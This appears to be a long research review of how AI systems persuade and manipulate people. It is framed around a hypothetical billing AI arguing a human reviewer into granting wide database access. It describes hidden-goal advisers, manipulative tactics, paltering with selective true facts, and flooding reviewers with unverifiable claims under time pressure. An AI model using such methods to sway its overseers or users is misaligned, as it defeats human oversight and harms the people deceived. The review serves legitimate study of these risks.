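The more the flashing X distracted students, the more they agreed with the weak arguments, because they were less able to think of the objections that came to students who gave the message their full attention. But distraction made the strong arguments less persuasive, because it interrupted the favourable thoughts that students would otherwise have had. Distracted students were therefore worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

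Distraction can therefore make people more receptive to weak arguments and less receptive to strong ones. A distracted billing reviewer might accept a poor reason for opening the whole customer database and also overlook a good reason for an urgent repair. However, the experiments used a recorded message that nobody could interrupt. In a text chat, a reviewer can reread an argument, unless the next message has already arrived and someone is waiting for a reply. Studies of AI conversations are needed to establish whether an AI system's speed and long replies have the same effect as distraction.

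### Reading in a hurry

Other research suggests that people who are short of time accept statements they know to be false, as well as failing to notice weak arguments. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Spinoza. In this account, understanding a statement involves briefly believing it, and rejecting it takes a second step that requires effort. Someone who runs out of time before the second step still believes the statement.

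In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people read about two robberies on a screen, after telling them that any text in red was false. The false statements made a crime sound worse to some readers and less serious to others. Readers who could concentrate then recommended a prison sentence of about 7 years if the false statements had made the crime sound worse, and about 6 years if they had made it sound less serious. Readers who also had to watch for a particular digit recommended about 11 years in the first case and 6 in the second. In a third experiment, the researchers hurried people instead of distracting them, and false information about a student affected how much the hurried readers liked him.

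Later researchers found limits to this effect. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe it or not*, found that it depended on whether a statement tells people anything when it is false. Learning that someone is not a liar, for instance, tells people something about him, whereas learning that a statement is false often gives them nothing to believe instead. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, found that people quickly rejected false statements on subjects they knew well, even while doing another task.

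*The power of the truth bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018), a more recent study using a similar courtroom task, found that information marked as false affected people's judgements whether or not they were distracted. If so, people can make this mistake without being hurried, and giving them more time may not prevent it. The finding that known falsehoods can influence a decision has therefore held up better than the claim that haste causes this.

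Background knowledge is probably the most useful of these limits for the billing reviewer. If the system generates a warning that a few hundred customers will be overcharged by Monday, someone who knows the billing schedule may see at once that no charges go out at the weekend. A colleague who doesn't would need time to look it up. In the experiments, the researchers told people which statements were false, but the reviewer has to find that out herself.

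### Deadlines in fraud

Fraudsters often invent a deadline. A message may say that a bank account will close within the hour, or a caller may claim to be a relative who needs money immediately. The deadline makes waiting feel risky and discourages the target from checking the story with anyone else.

Criminals' frequent use of time pressure doesn't show how much it adds to a fraud's success, because the same frauds also rely on fear, authority and plausible details. In *Why do people get phished?*, Vishwanath, Herath and colleagues (2011) surveyed people who had received a real phishing email designed to steal their login details. They concluded that urgent wording drew people's attention away from other signs of deception, such as a suspicious sender. That fits the distraction experiments, but a later survey can't establish how many people would have fallen for a calmer message.

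*Breaching the human firewall* (Butavicius and colleagues, 2016) tested emails that appealed to authority, to scarcity (such as an offer about to run out) or to what others were doing. Participants judged how safe it was to click a link in each email, and appeals to authority were the most effective at convincing them that a link was safe. The participants were judging emails for a study and faced no real deadline, so the result may understate the effect of a frightening one. It is still evidence against treating urgency as the most powerful part of a fraud.

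Hurry doesn't always make people comply. Darley and Batson (1973), in *"From Jerusalem to Jericho"*, sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway who seemed to need help. Of those in no hurry, 63% offered some help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. People in a hurry tend to carry on with what they were already doing. If the reviewer is trying to finish the billing run, she may approve the request because it helps her do that. If she is leaving, she may close the chat without answering.

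A deadline can also be real. If customers really will be overcharged on Saturday, waiting until Monday would harm them, and an honest system should tell the user so. The user can judge the claim properly only if she can check it before the deadline, which is one reason to consider a built-in delay as a safeguard.

### Ranking the evidence

The findings with the strongest support are that attention declines during long monitoring tasks and that people tend to miss rare problems. Researchers have found both in many settings, and both apply directly to someone who reads a long series of mostly harmless requests. But they concern whether a reviewer notices a bad request, and don't show what happens when the system argues with a reviewer who has noticed one.

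The next best supported claim is that severe sleep loss makes people more willing to sign something false. The effect was large, and the experiment measured compliance, but it had few participants and didn't test ordinary tiredness. The evidence on distraction is almost as strong. As predicted, distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance. But this finding is about persuasion, and applying it to requests requires a further inference.

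Approval fatigue is plausible but only partly established. The best evidence for it is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, which also shows that most people miss a dangerous command before they have had time to tire. The evidence is weaker still that urgency is what makes fraud succeed, or that haste makes people believe statements they know are false. The parole study is a poor basis for any estimate because the cases were not heard in random order.

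The last claim is that exerting self-control for a few minutes makes people much less able to refuse. Only small experiments have tested this directly, and researchers who studied thousands of people found almost no sign of the general effect it depends on.

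## How far AI systems change people's minds in conversation

Even a rested reviewer with plenty of time may approve something they shouldn't because they find the AI system's arguments convincing. Experiments in which people discuss policies, quiz questions and conspiracy theories with AI systems measure how often people are persuaded rather than how often they comply.

Older research found no clear advantage for AI systems over humans. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 people. AI systems and humans had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but AI systems were worse at changing what people intended to do. Most of the models described below didn't exist when the meta-analysis was published.

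### AI systems against trained persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give humans the best chance of beating an AI system. In their three policy experiments, which covered ten UK proposals, they randomly assigned each online participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the neutral control chat. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

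The human persuaders were ordinary online workers with no preparation, tournament winners, debaters, and canvassers. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

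The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could each win £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, depending on how they did compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Average shift (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
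| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted people by about 13 points on average. Their smallest lead was over the debaters, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points.

A group average could hide a few people who matched the AI, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The best one shifted people by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems. But most persuaders had only 10 to 25 conversations, so the statistical model pulled their scores towards their group's average to allow for luck. This adjustment could also hide real talent. Without it, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

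Practice against the AI didn't help much either. After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they shifted people by 9.7 points, about one point more than before, which could easily be due to chance. The AI still shifted people by 4.1 points more than they did.

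Average shifts don't show how many people changed sides. Of those who first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans. Some of that 48% would have changed sides anyway, because some people close to the middle of the scale will cross it when they answer again, even after a chat about something else. The share of opponents in the control group who crossed isn't in the paper's main text. If it was 10%, the AI changed the outcome for about 38 in every 100 opponents, and if it was 20%, for about 28. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is more reliable, because both figures include people who would have crossed anyway.

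These policy questions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiments can show that people changed their minds but not whether they should have.

### Speed and length

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this difference in speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the coached debaters with the slowed AI described earlier, which wrote at about human speed and length.

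The slowed AI and the debaters did equally well, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI had lost its advantage over the debaters, but it was still a very good persuader, since they had shifted people more than any other human group.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while the version limited to short, slow messages made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The Decoder reports a similar but weaker pattern from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which each extra claim added about 0.3 percentage points and claim density explained 44% of the differences between models.

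Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little persuasive effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The third would be the most worrying for a reviewer, because the number of arguments for a request is weak evidence of whether she should grant it.

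The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers never varied it alone, because slowing and shortening the messages changed several things at once. The slowed AI also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded no better. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. Each extra claim may add less persuasion than the last, or the debaters may have chosen theirs more carefully.

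### Checking 37 claims

The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A person who spent all of that time checking facts would have about 23 seconds for each of the 37 claims.

People also have to read the messages and answer them. If the AI sent six replies of 294 words each, someone reading 240 words a minute would need just over seven minutes to read the total of about 1,760 words. That leaves about 11 seconds per claim to check it, think about it and type a reply. This is a rough estimate, partly because the 14 minutes is a median that includes conversations with humans. But looking up one statistic usually takes longer than 11 seconds, so nobody could have checked more than a few of the claims during the chat.

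Participants mostly had to judge a claim by whether it sounded right, and they did this badly. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong. Inaccurate claims were just as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

If people can't detect inaccurate claims, making them doesn't leave a persuader less persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives some evidence of what happens as a result. The researchers tried several ways to make models more persuasive, and the methods that worked also made the models' claims less accurate, though nobody had told the models to lie.

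A reviewer doesn't need to check everything. The billing system might support its request with dozens of facts about databases, error rates and past faults, but the decision depends on perhaps two of them, whether customers will be overcharged and whether a narrower search would find the fault. Checking two claims in 14 minutes is much more manageable, but it's hard to pick out those two while more keep arriving.

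### How long the change lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 of them rated their agreement again.

Within a year, the AI's effect among these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect was about 1.5 points larger than the humans'.

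The researchers use this result to answer a possible criticism, that the AI may have persuaded people mainly by sending long messages instantly, which gave them little chance to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner, so in that case the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' effect. The AI kept about 14% of its effect, and the humans kept about 5%. The human figure is too uncertain for this comparison to rule the explanation out, but the comparison doesn't support it.

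Because the effect of persuasion fades, a single conversation matters much less for political opinions. Fading is less reassuring when the system has persuaded a reviewer to approve something, because a reviewer whose doubts return a month later can't take back customer records that the system has already copied.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Quiz questions have known answers, so researchers can tell whether persuasion helped or harmed someone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people answer ten two-option questions covering trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. For each question, the software secretly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or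 wrong answer.

Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers therefore had a reason to resist bad arguments that participants in the political experiments lacked. Because a wrong choice cost them money, their answers are also reasonably good evidence of what they believed.

People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and to 78.0% when a human did. It fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a human did.

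Liu and colleagues also report that people chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it. People get about 30% wrong on their own, so the 15-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. This fall was roughly twice as large as the one human persuaders caused.

The results depended on the model. In a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3, people overall chose the answer the AI argued for no more often than they did with human persuaders. The model had a reliable advantage only when it argued for the wrong answer, which people chose 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% with humans. The human figures came from the first experiment, so this comparison isn't randomised. The questions may also have been too easy to show an advantage when the AI argued for the right answer, since people who already get three quarters of the answers right have little room to improve.

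Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, and this lead fell by about one point with each further question. DeepSeek began about 7 points ahead and had lost its lead by the tenth question. The human persuaders' effectiveness stayed about the same throughout.

The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude was wrong. People followed its wrong advice about 1.6 points less often with each question, but they followed its right advice almost as often at the end as at the start. This is close to reliable resistance, because people became better at rejecting bad arguments without rejecting many good ones. Catching Claude in an error seems to have contributed. After someone stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong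 one, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human partner made no detectable difference.

These analyses need repeating because Liu and colleagues didn't plan them in advance. The quiz also made it unusually easy to learn, because the AI argued for the wrong answer about half of the time and most people knew enough trivia to notice when it did. A billing system that misled a reviewer about only 2 requests in 100 would give her very few chances to catch it, and her growing trust in it would be mostly justified.

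The quiz also suggested that AI persuades partly by sounding certain. Claude used more words like "absolutely" and "definitely", which statistically accounted for part of its lead. This explanation doesn't seem to hold generally. In the political experiments, the AI systems used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for confident and cautious wording didn't reduce their lead.

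### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth gives a persuader any advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft. They then talked with an AI system that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows how far people's belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

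| AI model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The study had no control group, because in similar earlier experiments people who discussed something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. When no rule required them to be accurate, the models were about as good at spreading doubtful beliefs as at correcting them. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the theory. They found its arguments stronger and said it told them more they hadn't heard before, which is understandable because invented facts would be new to them.

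Arguing against a false theory did produce large changes in belief more often than arguing for it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory mostly convinced people that it might be true, whereas arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up.

Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut its effect when promoting the theory by about two thirds and left its effect when correcting the theory almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than it had been without the accuracy instruction.

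Accurate claims could still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, promoting a theory raised belief in it by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A persuader can select true but suggestive facts and leave out their innocent explanation, a practice called paltering, which a reviewer would not detect by checking each claim. For example, a billing system might truthfully report that the last three faults of a certain kind led to overcharging but not mention that all three happened on a weekday.

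A fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. In 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. When Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro promoted a theory, more than 80% of their relevant claims were false. How well people resist false claims therefore depends heavily on which model is making them, and they may not have chosen the model.

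### What a correction can undo

The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The later experiments gave the same general result.

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the damage, and people did end up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below where they started, about twice the drop among those who were misled and then corrected. The two conversations had different aims, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap leaves open the possibility that the false claims had some lasting effect.

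The conditions for the correction were also ideal. People received it immediately, it addressed the specific claims each of them had heard, and it began with an admission from the people who had arranged the deception. A reviewer who has approved a request usually gets no such message. For a correction to help her, someone else would have to read the conversation and find the falsehoods before the system acted on her approval.

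### Who is easier to persuade

Costello and colleagues combined their four experiments to see which characteristics were associated with larger changes in belief. People with more trust in AI moved further toward whichever position the AI argued for. Frequent AI users moved less, and so did more educated people, though only slightly. Age, religion and political views made no reliable difference.

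Nobody assigned people to trust AI or to use it often, so these are only correlations. Frequent users may have learned what chatbots get wrong, or sceptical and well-informed people may use them more. The first explanation would fit the quiz result, in which experience with an unreliable AI made people more resistant to it.

Knowing more about the subject also seemed to reduce the AI's persuasive advantage over humans, but only slightly. In the political experiments, that advantage was about 7 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

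### Tailoring arguments to the person

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 people and 19 models, personal data made AI systems only slightly more persuasive, despite the common fear that they will use it to find each individual's weak points. The researchers gave models a person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and trained some on information such as age, gender and party. Across all these methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5.

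Earlier research had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages GPT-4 had tailored to a person and messages it hadn't. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found much the same. However, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* cites evidence that tailoring works in various settings, and notes that most scholars accept that it can persuade.

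These results concern facts the AI has about someone before the conversation starts, so they don't show that responding to what the person says is useless. The billing system didn't need the reviewer's age or politics, because she told it her objections.

How developers trained a model affected its persuasiveness more than access to users' personal data did. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently, differed by 3.5 points, while a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model predicted a gain of only about 1.6 points. For open-source models, generating at least 12 replies at each turn and sending the one most likely to persuade added 2.3 points. An organisation that wants a persuasive system therefore doesn't need the largest model or personal data on its users.

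### Objections to the experiments

AI systems don't always persuade people more than humans or simple texts do. Walter (2025) found in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* that chatbots reduced polarisation, but no more than paid humans or a static text did. Argyle and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, which conflicts with the large gains from conversation reported earlier. The experiments used different models, topics and instructions, so the AI's advantage may depend on some of these.

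The participants in all these studies had also volunteered. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they were online survey takers who had agreed to talk, and many took part several times. The researchers reply that the AI's lead over humans was just as clear in people's first session and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. This is a good answer to doubts about whether AI is more persuasive than humans, but it doesn't show how far the AI would move people who would never have agreed to such a conversation.

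Volunteers might also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this would not easily explain an effect that lasts for months. But only 1.9 of the original 12.9 points lasted, so this shows only that some of the change was real. The AI's advantage over human persuaders is harder to explain this way, because people who talked with humans had the same reason to please the researchers.

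Another objection is that the persuaders were strangers to the participants. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, and a message from a friend or a doctor can be unusually persuasive. The researchers accept that the AI's lead may not extend to such cases. They compared AI with unfamiliar humans, so their results don't show whether a reviewer would believe an AI system over a colleague she trusts.

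Text may favour the AI too. Humans might do better face to face or by voice, where they can show sympathy and aren't expected to produce 294 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues answer that in large studies video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and that attentive listening on video calls did not increase persuasion. They also concede that their software may have slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The AI's lead depended on speed and length, so a debater with ready-made arguments to paste in might have closed part of the gap. Text is still the normal setting for someone who supervises an AI system through a chat window.

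The most important doubt is whether people held these views firmly enough to defend them. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about. This allowed a fair comparison between raising and lowering belief, but it can't show what would happen to committed believers or sceptics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that changing a quiz answer has few social consequences. The policy experiments offer some evidence against this doubt, because the AI's persuasive advantage over humans was larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal. But this could be because people who already agreed had less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, which many people hold strongly.

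A change of belief doesn't always affect what people are willing to do in public, where they seem to be more careful than they are about their private beliefs. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant, although belief had changed by about as much in both directions.

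## Whether people do what an AI system asks

An AI system may change what someone believes without getting them to do what it asks. To measure how often people comply, researchers have to give them something to do, such as signing a petition, donating money or choosing a product.

### Opinions and signatures

In their paper on debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. They cite the petition experiments mentioned earlier, which several of them, including Hackenburg, had run. In those experiments, AI systems talked with 14,779 UK adults, for about seven minutes at a time, about causes such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The AI was instructed to get people to sign a real petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address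 and agree to receive updates from the campaign, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, people who talked with the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely. The first experiment also measured three other actions, shown here on the same 0-to-100 scale.

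| Action | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 |
| Leaving a donation with the campaign instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 |
| Share of one's own bonus donated | +4.9 |
| Clicks, out of 100, to raise more money for the campaign | +2.3 |

The AI had the least effect on the two actions that required money or effort. But it was instructed to get signatures, so people may also have been less inclined to do things it hadn't pressed them to do. The result for clicking depended heavily on one petition and was not statistically significant without it.

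The correlation of 0.05 mentioned earlier is across 15 versions of the AI, not individual people. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, also far from significant. People whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign than people whose opinions didn't.

With so few versions to compare, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. The eight strategies also raised signatures by similar amounts, so there was little variation to explain. The finding is therefore weaker than "uncorrelated" suggests, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI systems with larger effects on opinions will also have larger effects on actions.

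People's reports of how much they had learned are clearer evidence that the effects on opinions and on signatures have different causes. In the first experiment, the versions that people said they learned most from also changed their opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but they got no more signatures (−0.15). The small number of versions can't explain such a large difference, and the second experiment produced almost the same figures.

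One of the eight strategies resembled foot-in-the-door. The AI led people through increasingly specific commitments, from values they shared to an explicit pledge. This raised signatures by 20.6 points, compared with 16.2 for giving information about the issue and 23.7 for a version that could combine all the strategies. The gain over giving information was only about 4 points, in line with the modest average effects in older research.

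### Giving away a bonus

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give people concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After about ten minutes of conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

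People who talked with the AI gave 21.3p more than those who had a neutral chat (95% confidence interval 16.6p to 26.0p). Those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the neutral group (1.5p to 11.6p). The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect is uncertain. The direct comparison is more precise, and it shows that people gave 14.7p more after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser (11.3p to 18.1p).

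The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave 12.9p more on average. Suppose that 80 in every 100 people gave 60p each after talking with a canvasser. The average across all 100 would be 48p. If 86 gave 72.9p each after talking with the AI, the average would be about 62.7p, which is 14.7p more. The six extra donors would account for less than a third of that difference, and larger gifts would account for the rest.

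The AI's lead over the canvassers in getting people to give at all was much smaller than the headline figure. Deciding whether to give is like the choice facing a reviewer who can only approve or refuse. Deciding to give a larger amount is more like the choice of a reviewer who would have granted some access anyway and ends up granting more.

Participants also rated their partner on seven ways of getting people to act, and the AI scored higher on all of them. The largest differences were in helping people plan when and how to act (15.0 points) and in leading them towards firmer commitments (12.6 points). But the researchers acknowledge that the AI may have scored higher on everything just because it was more convincing, so these ratings don't show which approach worked.

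About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 in a follow-up survey and let them decide again how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these donations. People who had talked with the AI gave an estimated 1.4p more than those who had talked with a canvasser, with an interval from 2.2p less to 5.0p more. The AI seems to have got people to give once without making them lasting supporters of the charity. The survey didn't test whether they would give again if the AI asked again.

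### Petitions, investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues tested more kinds of commitment in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants read the one-sided information cards described earlier. The others had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. One version of the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, and the other to avoid deceiving people or inventing information.

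Afterwards, the researchers invited everyone to make two commitments. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to discuss their investment plan with an adviser and stake a small bonus on it. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser about a food supplement and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only at the end.

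| Commitment | After reading cards | After talking with the manipulative AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: sign a petition | 33.6% | 40.3% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donate | 12.1% | 14.7% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: see an adviser | 17.0% | 19.7% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: stake the bonus | 52.1% | 62.3% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: see an adviser | 20.4% | 21.4% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
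| Health: pay for a trial supply | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Results clearly changed only for the petition and the staked bonus. The version without manipulative instructions showed the same pattern, with odds ratios of 1.25 for the petition and 1.38 for the bonus.

People's beliefs changed more than their commitments did. Among people who initially opposed the option that the manipulative AI promoted, the odds of switching sides were 3.44 times as high with the AI as with the cards in finance, 2.10 times as high in policy and 1.42 times as high in health. In finance, the share who switched funds was 30 percentage points higher with the AI, but the share who staked their bonus was only 10 points higher. In health, 55% switched supplements after talking with the AI and 46% after reading the cards, but the AI had no detectable effect on either commitment.

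The AI argued for a policy, a fund or a supplement, but the offer that followed came from the study, so none of these commitments was quite a response to a request from the AI. The petition also always matched the view the person held at the end. Someone who still disagreed with the AI saw the opposite petition and couldn't count towards the AI's success, so the extra signatures partly repeat the finding that beliefs changed. In finance, people staked their bonus on whatever plan they had settled on, even one the AI had argued against. Talking the plan over may simply have made them more confident in it.

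The model's behavior may explain the weak health results. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, and the researchers suspect that its safety training was partly responsible. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. The AI without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had (odds ratio 0.73).

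### Differences between countries

Results differed by country on every measure that Akbulut and colleagues used. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US results differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, people in India were more likely to make both kinds of commitment even though their existing beliefs had strengthened less often, which again suggests that beliefs and actions do not always change together.

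However, these comparisons combine people who talked with the AI and people who only read cards. They show that participants in India agreed to more, but not that the AI had a larger effect on them. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied between countries, so nationality isn't the only possible explanation.

### More manipulation, similar results

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet 40.3% of people signed the petition after talking with the first version and 38.8% after talking with the second, and almost identical shares donated (14.7% and 14.6%).

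The number of tactics is a poor guide to success, but the instructions to manipulate did help in some cases. In health, 55% of people switched to the supplement that the manipulative AI promoted, compared with 41% for the other version.

Individual tactics also had mixed results. People tended to change less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. But the researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the differences. For example, the AI may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

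### Advisers with a hidden goal

Choices about petitions and investments have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to say whether the people who went along with the AI made a mistake. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people problems with a right answer. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

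Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser tried to help, another had a hidden goal of steering people toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the adviser that had only a hidden goal, and 12.8% of the time with the helpful one. For purchases, the rate with the hidden goal was about 62%. The paper reports the helpful adviser's rate as 35.8% in its abstract but 28.3% in its results, so the gap was about 26 or 34 percentage points, depending on which figure is correct.

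Some of these moves were from one harmful option to another, so not every one meant giving up a good choice. The lost benefit is easier to interpret. The helpful adviser moved people towards the best product in 31.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for the adviser with a hidden goal.

The list of tactics added no detectable harm, which fits the policy results from Akbulut and colleagues, but it may have made the adviser more conspicuous. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general impressions of the shopping advisers, 28.9% of people who had talked to the adviser with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the one without it. However, the choices were hypothetical and made for an imaginary shopper, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly and had little reason to be suspicious.

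In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book they would actually receive from a catalogue. A random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
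| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

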